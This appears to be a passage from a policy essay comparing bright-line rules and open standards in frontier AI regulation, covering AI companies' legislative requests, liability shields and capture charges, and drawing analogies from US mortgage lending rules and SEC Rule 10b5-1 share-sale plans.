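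Frontier developers are few and large, so the case of a single company fits them better than the case of many companies. But a standard can be the better choice even for a single company if the cost of adjusting is moderate, because a company that finds the measure very expensive can drop it later. Kotowski and colleagues also assume that the regulator serves the public, knows what the measure is worth and enforces the law perfectly. They describe rules as immune to strategic behaviour because their regulator writes the rule from what it already knows. A real regulator would probably ask developers what compliance would cost, and they could exaggerate.

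### Influence over the text and over enforcement

A company that wants a favourable rule has to influence the text before it becomes law. It may lobby in private, but rivals and journalists can read the resulting rule. A number that favours the company may then stay in the statute for decades. With an open standard, the company can wait and try to influence how an agency interprets it. If the agency accepts weak tests as "reasonable" or never opens an investigation, outsiders may have no decision to challenge.

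For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about both kinds of influence. The 17 interviews were with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

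Most of the experts were more worried that companies would obtain weak rules, or none, than that they would use strict ones against competitors. Only three interviews discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry hardly mattered "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other said that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, an argument that is much weaker now. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy. The study reports what experts believed before the main state laws passed, so it can't show what influence companies had on those laws.

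One expert described efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute threshold. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue "in the … technical weeds" because they have more data than legislators do. This is a drawback of detailed rules, since the people with the most technical knowledge often work for the companies being regulated.

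The experts said less about enforcement, probably because there was not yet any general-purpose AI law to enforce. One pointed to discriminatory housing advertisements on Facebook, where officials had let companies break old rules for years because the officials didn't understand the technology. Regulators also struggled to enforce the GDPR. In a survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of 30 national data-protection authorities reported too few staff, too little money or too little technical capacity. No regulator fined a website over its use of cookies until December 2020, and in the meantime the industry decided for itself what counted as compliance. The weak enforcement may have been due to neglect, but a company trying to weaken it would have wanted much the same outcome.

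Google has proposed a regulator that industry would help fund and govern, which could give industry still more influence over enforcement. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) proposes requiring a public-interest majority on the regulator's board. Courts are harder to influence this way because lawsuits over reasonable care spread decisions among many judges, juries and state attorneys general.

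### The capture charges of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. By August, David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, was repeating that charge. According to Kahn, Sacks called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily meet. He also said that a federal AI agency would leave models in long queues for approval, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the offices that issue American driving licences.

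Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He gave the $500 million threshold in SB 53 as an example, and said that the testing Anthropic had proposed would be stricter for frontier models than for others. He was wrong to say that SB 53 completely exempts companies below that threshold, because those that train a frontier model must still report critical safety incidents. But the law puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, which counts against Sacks's argument. Kahn accepts that large companies probably find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

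In September, Amodei called for slower AI development and for permission for competitors to coordinate the slowdown, which antitrust law normally forbids. Sacks answered that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down, but should stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would override product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Two days later Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'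 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The cartel charge is stronger than the one about compliance costs. Leading developers that agreed to slow down together could each save money without falling behind the others, much like Buchanan and Tullock's factories. In his August post, Amodei argued that pacing would restrain only the very best models, which would let challengers catch up and hurt the leaders' business. That seems right until the challengers reach the limit. It would then restrain them too, and the leaders would still have the customers they had already won. Much would depend on who set the limit and how often they raised it.

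Some people who distrust the companies still want them regulated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic is winning. Those who allege regulatory capture can also have their own interests. Wei and colleagues note that companies sometimes make the accusation when it suits them, and weak rules would benefit many investors.

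Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest. A developer could therefore cause capture despite being sincere, or support a good law out of self-interest. One test of a developer's motives is whether it still supports a rule without the protection or exemption it requested alongside the rule. Sacks proposed something like this when he told the companies to slow down and ask for nothing in return. A refusal would prove little, though, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind, and one that agreed a slowdown with its rivals might break antitrust law.

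A developer's support for a rule is better evidence of sincerity if the rule costs it more than its rivals and gives it no legal protection. Anthropic's backing for SB 53 partly meets that test. But Anthropic had published its own safety framework well before SB 53, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to match them at no extra cost to the large companies. Support for a duty to do something the developer had not yet done would be stronger evidence, provided its private lobbying matched its public position. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

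## What have frontier AI developers asked lawmakers for?

A company that asks for "clear rules" may want a clear duty, a clear legal consequence or both. A bright-line rule makes the duty specific. The consequence is clear only if a developer knows what will happen once it complies, for example that it may release its model on a given date or that nobody can sue it.

A law can specify what a developer must do without settling whether compliance protects the developer from liability. It might require a developer to publish a safety plan and then bar lawsuits against the developer, or it might require the same plan and still let a jury find the developer careless. If developers mainly want to limit what they pay, their requests should focus on liability.

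### California moves from reasonable care to published plans

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, relied on an open standard. It required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill covered models above fixed thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs. It also required their developers to write a safety plan, hire an auditor every year and be able to shut the model down.

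An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety, created a new state agency and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm had occurred. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill only if he changed it. It asked for fewer prescribed measures, because best practice was still changing, and for a law that held companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. It did not ask for a list of tests that would count as enough. Under its proposal, a court would consider the quality of a company's own safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. That is close to a pure open standard, although a company that writes its own plan has some influence over how a court will judge it.

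Wiener made many of the changes, and in August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier risks. Meta objected that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would be liable for what other people did with the models. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. The companies argued much more about who should regulate and who should be liable than about how precise the duty should be.

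Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He mainly criticized its clearest bright line, the size threshold, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, which has no duty of reasonable care. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer writes the commitments in it and decides how much risk to accept.

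SB 53 also made the penalties smaller and easier to predict. Under SB 1047, a developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train its model for a first violation that caused serious harm. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the maximum would have been $100 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Neither bill gave developers immunity from ordinary lawsuits.

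Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom in August 2025 to propose instead that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already signed both, so its proposal would have guaranteed that California would treat it as compliant. By June 2026, OpenAI listed SB 53 among the state laws it supported (OpenAI, 2026).

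### Europe's missing technical standards

In the EU, companies asked for more detail before they had to comply. The AI Act imposes broad duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and relies on technical standards to specify what those duties require. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to have met the duties they cover, unless shown otherwise. But the bodies writing the standards fell behind, and companies faced a deadline without knowing what they had to do to qualify for this presumption.

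In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the European Commission to delay the AI Act's main duties by two years. Mistral, the French developer of language models, was among them, but most of the others use AI more than they build it. A trade association whose members include Google and Meta also asked for a pause.

The Commission refused at first. In November it proposed that the high-risk duties should start only once technical standards or other guidance were ready, or on a final date if they were not. The European Parliament and the member states accepted a delay but preferred fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Companies got more time, but no guarantee that the standards would be ready by then.

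The separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter more to frontier developers, took effect in August 2025 as planned. The code of practice for meeting them had come out only about three weeks earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it anyway. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The delay is therefore better evidence of what European industry wanted than of what the leading American developers wanted.

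### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's plan comes closest to a system of bright-line rules. The company's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. It would be partly modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The FARO's board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives, and the organization could pay enough to attract AI specialists.

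The FARO would develop "objective scientific measures" of safety and security and apply them consistently to every frontier model. Google accepts that these measures don't exist yet. It would use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations only as a placeholder, because most researchers think a count of operations covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Google would replace the threshold with a test of what a model can do, such as whether it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

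Until the benchmarks are ready, each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check that it had followed the framework. These audits would be procedural, with substantive audits coming later. A developer that promised three tests for biological risk and ran all three would pass a procedural audit, even if the tests were too easy to reveal anything.

Google also asks for three protections for the companies under audit. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, which are published descriptions of models. Companies could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report. The final report would go to the FARO in confidence. Each protection has a reasonable purpose, since an audit could leak trade secrets or security weaknesses. Together they would also make an audit much less likely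 to surprise or embarrass a developer, since an auditor who sees only the model card, for example, may never learn that an engineer objected to one of the tests.

Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model appropriately. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares five companies' positions, describes this as certification rather than a discretionary power to block a release.

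### Anthropic's deadlines and open questions

Anthropic (2026) published its own framework for legislation in the same month, with many bright-line rules. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That compute threshold is a tenth of Google's placeholder, so a company with $1 billion in AI revenue and a model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under Anthropic's proposal but not, at first, under Google's. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

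The evaluator's work would be much less predictable than Google's procedural audit. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and the unredacted risk report, and would publish its own view of whether the report's conclusions were right. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and it offers lawmakers several options for doing so. An agency might fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The meaning of "significant" remains open, but one option would limit the agency's discretion by letting it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant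 risk, and not on its own assessment. Another would require the agency to go to court first.

Anthropic asks for less protection from liability than almost any company would be expected to want. It proposes that compliance with a federal law should not "itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It also wants Congress to displace state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures, and only for the specific functions the federal law takes over. The safe harbours Anthropic requests elsewhere in the document would protect companies that share security research and threat information with each other and the government.

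Anthropic's chief executive went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would be a bright-line rule requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. That would leave developers with less certainty than a single national rule.

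### OpenAI's deadline for the government

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would set a deadline for the regulator. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. Developers would publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded. Pielemeier and colleagues found no OpenAI position on whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, but they were working from other OpenAI documents.

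If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for its evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the law allowed four weeks and CAISI, short of staff, needed six. The developer would know its release date in advance, and the public would get the model before the evaluation results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release.

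Other parts of the blueprint are closer to open standards. Developers would have to "implement appropriate safeguards" and explain why their handling of any remaining risk was appropriate. An independent auditor would check their compliance every year. Once a comprehensive federal law was in place, Congress would preempt state laws about the same frontier risks. OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm, which leaves room for narrower ones. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the blueprint states this as a single principle without details.

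OpenAI prefers rules that work before harm occurs. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) calls for "a consistent and repeatable approach" to testing and hopes that CAISI can help prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Anthropic asked for almost the reverse in 2024. By September OpenAI wanted mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, and shared safety criteria for when development should slow or stop, according to Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

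### Microsoft's licence and Meta's refusal

In May 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a new federal agency and for licences to operate the most powerful AI tools, according to Treasury & Risk's *Microsoft calls for a new U.S. agency to regulate AI* (2023). A developer with a licence knows that it may go ahead, but how well it can predict whether it will get one depends on the conditions for approval. If the agency can refuse whenever it thinks a model is too dangerous, the developer is subject to an open standard and may have to wait months for a decision.

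In 2026, Microsoft's Brad Smith complained that "without rules, businesses can't plan" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). That June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk. A few weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. The two companies went through different processes, and the government published no criteria for either. Smith still thought the government had been right to act on the risk, and he wanted it to have better tools for doing so. A developer in that position could reasonably want a bright-line rule even if it didn't fear lawsuits, because the alternative was an official's unexplained decision.

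Meta rejects the idea of pre-release review. In August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that close collaboration between companies and the government would be more productive than "a rigid process and review timeline", according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). He argued that even a month's delay could put American leadership at risk. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Meta would instead let the government see models while they are still being trained. An independent board that Meta set up would approve the safety criteria for its releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

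Meta's public argument even relies on an open standard. In a September post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that AI companies "face significant liability if their models cause harm" and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. The argument is odd because Meta was fighting large lawsuits over its social media apps, including one in which four states wanted $1.4 trillion. Meta may find it easier to defend existing liability as an alternative to new rules than to accept it when a court applies it.

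### Who asked for protection from lawsuits?

Frontier AI developers have asked lawmakers for different things, though critics often accuse the whole industry of wanting immunity. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout writes that AI companies have asked for a special regulator, preemption of state laws and immunity from antitrust law. She interprets these requests as a demand to escape tort law as well. Google proposed the regulator, which the industry would fund, and OpenAI wants preemption for frontier risks. Anthropic's chief executive asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown with competitors, but he had also publicly opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws before the Senate dropped it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

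In June 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products at work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and it would lose its protection if it acted recklessly. The bill offered fairly certain protection in return for a fairly specific duty. It is weak evidence of what any particular developer had requested, because it shows only what one senator was willing to offer.

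The clearest case of a frontier developer backing a liability shield is OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 3444. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that it would have protected frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer only had to publish a safety plan and avoid causing the harm "intentionally or recklessly". A developer that had published a plan would therefore not have been liable for a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness, however large. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set a very low bar, since the law doesn't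 usually require proof of intent or recklessness for highly dangerous activities.

In April OpenAI defended the approach of SB 3444, and Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed a competing bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child physical injury or severe emotional distress. OpenAI changed its public position in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), a report in the newsletter Transformer. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state and national rules, had said nothing about the safe harbour, and had never meant to endorse a system without liability.

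OpenAI supported a bill whose central provision was a shield from lawsuits over mass deaths, and disavowed that provision only after the public reaction. On the most charitable reading, it had been willing to accept the shield without comment. OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed SB 3261's successor, SB 315, which requires outside audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. When OpenAI endorsed the bill in September 2026, Lehane described it only as a process for designating qualified independent assessors, so the endorsement isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted the earlier defence.

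That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to support liability protection for AI companies. His refusal doesn't show which company had asked for it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had already rejected blanket immunity in writing.

### Fixed duties or fixed consequences?

The table classifies the main requests on the two questions.

| Company and date | Request | How specific is the duty? | How certain is the consequence? |
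|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Licences for the most powerful AI | Depends on the licence conditions | A licence permits operation |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | Changes to SB 1047 | Low: reasonable care, judged partly by the company's own plan | Low: liability after a catastrophe |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Credit in California for other commitments | High: sign the EU code or a federal agreement | High: the state treats the developer as compliant |
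| OpenAI, April 2026 | SB 3444, whose shield it later disavowed | Fairly high: publish a plan and avoid recklessness | High: no liability for the largest harms |
| Google, June 2026 | FARO | High for audits, and later for safety benchmarks | Fairly high: the developer attests and then releases |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Federal framework | High for reports and deadlines, low for acceptable risk | Low: possible blocking and no immunity |
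| OpenAI, June 2026 | Federal blueprint | High for testing and audits, low for acceptable risk | High for release dates, low for lawsuits |
| Meta, August 2026 | Collaboration instead of fixed review | Low | High for release, low for lawsuits |

The three detailed plans of June 2026, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all contain fixed procedures. Each company would accept a duty to publish a framework, undergo an outside check and report incidents. None of the plans sets a fixed level of risk that a model must not exceed. Google's benchmarks might eventually set one, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI capability in late November, but in June each company left open the hardest judgement, which is how much risk to allow. The claim that developers prefer bright-line rules is therefore true mainly of procedure.

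The companies differ much more over consequences. OpenAI and Google want a developer to know when it can release a model. Meta wants developers to be free to release models without going through a procedure. Anthropic is willing to let a regulator or court stop a release. Except for Anthropic, the companies seem to ask publicly for certainty about release more consistently than for immunity from lawsuits, perhaps because certainty is easier to defend. It may also be worth more, since a three-month delay to a model that earns $1 billion a month would cost $3 billion in revenue even if the model never harmed anyone.

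### When the line binds the developer

Anthropic's safety policy is the best evidence that developers can dislike bright lines. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy specified the safeguards required at each level of AI capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published risk reports and on goals that the company can revise. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This change replaced a rule with something closer to a standard that Anthropic applies itself.

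Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that nobody would benefit if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements. It had found its thresholds hard to apply, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. In May 2025, for instance, it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that it did.

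Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were failing to keep up with capabilities. He warned that without thresholds that trigger a response, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The timing is also awkward for Anthropic, because a promise to pause is easy to make while models are weak, and the company dropped its promise as the conditions that would require a pause were becoming more likely.

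Still, a company can oppose a bright-line rule that binds only itself and support one that binds everybody without contradicting itself, because only the first lets competitors catch up. Amodei's November proposals fit that explanation, as does Anthropic's experimental, self-imposed 14-day wait, which is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. But Lotz reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, even though Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The company is evidently willing to slow down alone when it can choose the moment, but it gave up a promise made years in advance.

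OpenAI also leaves itself room for judgement. Since April 2025, its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In September Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop when going ahead posed "an unacceptable safety risk", and OpenAI would decide which risks were unacceptable.

Public positions don't always match what companies and their leaders do elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act originally required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement after industry opposition, according to the Transformer report. OpenAI now supports both the RAISE Act and outside audits, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the act. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are not OpenAI's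 policy, but they are still relevant to judging what the company wants.

A formal endorsement at least shows what a company is willing to defend in public, and it makes a later reversal embarrassing. When a company opposes a bill that would benefit it, that is stronger evidence that its position is sincere. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which would have shielded it as well as OpenAI. The stance may have helped Anthropic's business, since it markets itself as the careful company, but it gave legislators a reason to reject protection that could have been worth billions to Anthropic after a disaster.

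## What did financial firms do when they could choose between a rule and a standard?

American mortgage lenders have been able to choose between an open standard and a bright-line rule since January 2014. A law passed after the 2008 financial crisis forbids them to make a home loan without a "reasonable and good faith determination" that the borrower can repay it. A lender can meet that standard by weighing eight factors, such as income, debts and credit history, and defending its judgement in court if the borrower sues. Or it can make a "qualified mortgage", which the law presumes to comply because it meets fixed conditions. These choices cost lenders money, so they are better evidence of what companies want than a letter to a legislator.

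A qualified mortgage could last at most 30 years, could not have interest-only payments, and usually could not carry fees above 3% of the loan. The borrower's monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, could not exceed 43% of monthly income before tax. The lender got a full safe harbour if the interest rate was close to the market rate, but only a rebuttable presumption of compliance if it was higher.

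Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and the 43% limit did not apply to loans they were allowed to buy. The limit mainly affected "jumbo" loans, which are too large for the two companies to buy and made up about 5% of the market. Economists could therefore compare jumbo loans with smaller, exempt loans.

### Lenders avoid the open duty

*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020) used changes in the exempt loans to estimate what jumbo lending would have looked like without the law. In the law's first year, 15% of jumbo loans above the 43% line disappeared. Another 20% moved below it, which borrowers could do by making a larger down payment or buying a cheaper house. Lenders charged 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more for the remaining loans above the line, which cost the average affected borrower roughly $1,700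 to $2,600 over five years.

The higher price roughly matched the legal risk. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which wrote the detailed rules, had estimated that a successful borrower would win about $30,000, or over $50,000 if the lender had tried to foreclose. It thought lawsuits would be rare, so the expected cost came to only 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points on the interest rate. But lending fell about ten times as much as DeFusco and colleagues would expect from borrowers' reaction to the higher price, so much of the fall must have come from lenders refusing to make the loans. The fall was steepest among lenders that relied on brokers to collect borrowers' documents. These lenders risked being sued over the brokers' mistakes, although no borrower had yet brought such a suit.

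The CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019) found an even larger effect at nine big lenders. Between 2014 and 2016, the law eliminated 63% to 70% of the home-purchase loans they would otherwise have approved above the line and outside the exemption. The estimates may differ because the CFPB looked at approved applications over three years, while DeFusco and colleagues looked at completed jumbo loans in the first year. The nine lenders gave up $20 million to $26 million a year in profit, a small amount for large banks. Their responses varied widely, which the CFPB thinks is because the industry had no shared way to measure the legal risk, though it has one for the risk of default.

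In theory, uncertain liability can make a company either too careful or too careless. These lenders could also stop making the loans.

### Did fewer borrowers default?

The 43% limit did little to prevent defaults. The CFPB found that approval rates above the limit fell for borrowers at every level of income and credit score, while the share who fell seriously behind within two years stayed at 0.6%. It concluded that lenders were probably trying to avoid lawsuits rather than borrowers who were unlikely to repay. DeFusco and colleagues estimated that the same shift in lending, if it had applied to the whole market before the crisis, would have lowered the five-year default rate on loans made in 2007 and 2008 by about 0.2 percentage points. Up to 24% of loans made in 2007 defaulted. Jumbo loans above 43% had performed no worse than those just below it.

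The other fixed conditions seem better chosen. The CFPB found that, among mortgages made between 2005 and 2007 that went into foreclosure within two years, 50% to 60% had features the law now restricts, such as undocumented income or low early payments that later jumped. Those loans had mostly vanished before 2014, so the law didn't remove them, though it may help keep them from returning. Lenders had the same legal reason to obey every condition, whether or not it had much to do with default.

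Some evidence also favours the open standard. Among exempt loans above 43%, the share of borrowers who fell behind rose from 0.6% to 1.0%, while it stayed flat for the loans that lenders had to justify case by case. Lenders apparently picked strong borrowers for these loans. They also made far fewer of them, and because credit was already tight in 2014, the difference might be larger or smaller in a boom.

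### A fixed line that kept moving

Even the 43% limit was not always clear. Lenders complained that they could not tell how to count the income of self-employed or irregularly paid borrowers, and the CFPB accepted that there was sometimes "no bright line criterion" for doing so. Many lenders preferred the exemption, under which they could use Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software to check whether a loan was eligible.

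The exemption made the lenders' legal protection depend on criteria that two companies could change. In July 2017 Fannie Mae relaxed its software's treatment of borrowers with high debts relative to their income. Loans with debt-to-income ratios above 45% rose from 6% of its purchases in June to 19% in December, and Fannie Mae tightened the criteria again the following March. The conditions for a safe harbour therefore changed twice in a year without any change to the law. A safe harbour for AI developers who follow an outside body's technical standard could change in the same way, unless the statute named a particular version of the standard.

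The CFPB eventually dropped the 43% limit. Under its *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020), most loans qualify if their interest rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above a market benchmark. Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, so the new test uses lenders' own judgement of the risk, which they have a commercial reason to get right. The full safe harbour still ends at 1.5 points. The CFPB's earlier assessment had found no sign that lenders were pricing loans just under that line. This is weak evidence that they valued a rebuttable presumption almost as highly as the safe harbour, because few borrowers paid such high rates at the time and an older rule had already made lenders check that those borrowers could repay.

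The White House's *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, an executive order of March 2026, asks the CFPB to consider a broader safe harbour for loans that smaller banks keep on their books, and a "materiality-based standard" in place of fixed deadlines for giving borrowers information. The CFPB invited comments on such changes until 10 August, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Requests Information on Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*. These changes would extend the bright-line rule that protects banks from lawsuits and loosen one that only creates paperwork, which is probably what a bank trying to cut its costs would ask for.

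### Executives who schedule their share sales

US law forbids executives to sell their company's shares while they know something important that the public does not. Executives nearly always know something of this kind, so in 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10b5-1 to give them a defence. At a time when they have no inside information, executives write a plan that fixes the amounts, prices and dates of future sales, or a formula for them. If news breaks around the time of a sale, they can point to the plan. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule as procedures that provide an affirmative defence, meaning that the executive has to prove compliance.

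The original rule left two gaps. It set no minimum wait between adopting a plan and making the first sale, so an executive could adopt a plan on Monday and sell on Tuesday. It also let executives cancel their plans. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the SEC reasoned that securities fraud requires an actual trade, so canceling a plan could not be fraud.

Suppose an executive plans to sell a share next month, when it will trade at $100, and learns shortly before the sale what the company is about to announce. The news is equally likely to raise the price to $120 or cut it to $80. The executive cancels the sale if the news is good, keeping a share worth $120, and otherwise sells at $100. The executive ends up with $110 on average, compared with $100 for one who never cancels.

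Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that sales under Rule 10b5-1 plans tended to come after a company had done well and before it did badly. If the rule had worked as intended, these sales should have shown no special timing. Executives with plans also did better than colleagues who sold without them. In a 2006 draft, as reported by Mondaq, trades under plans beat the market by more than 6% over six months, compared with 1.9% for other executives' trades. (A seller beats the market if the share does worse than the market after the sale.) The draft covered more than 100,000 trades by over 3,000 executives.

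Sen disputed this result. Sen examined sales reported between January 2003 and June 2006 and found that returns after planned sales were close to zero and no different from returns after other sales. Sen argued that the usual way of averaging gives too little weight to sales that were followed by a rise in the share price, which makes executives' timing look better than it was.

Larcker and colleagues instead asked which plans looked suspicious. They had data on 20,595 plans and $105.3 billion of sales between January 2016 and May 2020, according to Vega Economics (2021). They identified three warning signs: a short wait before the first sale, a plan that covered only one sale, and a sale just before the company announced its earnings. Of the plans adopted in a given quarter, 38% produced a sale before that quarter's earnings announcement, Knowledge at Wharton reports. Larcker and colleagues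 could not establish whether any particular executive had used inside information, as Cooley PubCo (2021) points out. Their finding that a minority of executives abused the plans could be consistent with Sen's finding, because a few well-timed sales may hardly affect an average. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found that chief executives also seemed to gain by cancelling plans selectively and by setting minimum prices for their sales.

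The SEC tightened the conditions in December 2022, sixteen years after Jagolinzer's draft. Directors and officers now have to wait at least 90 days before the first sale, and other employees have to wait 30. NASPP, a trade association for people who run employee share plans, lists further limits on overlapping plans and on plans for a single sale. Most of the new conditions are bright lines, but the SEC also required executives to act in good faith throughout the life of a plan, which is an open standard. Executives may still cancel a plan, but companies now have to disclose it.

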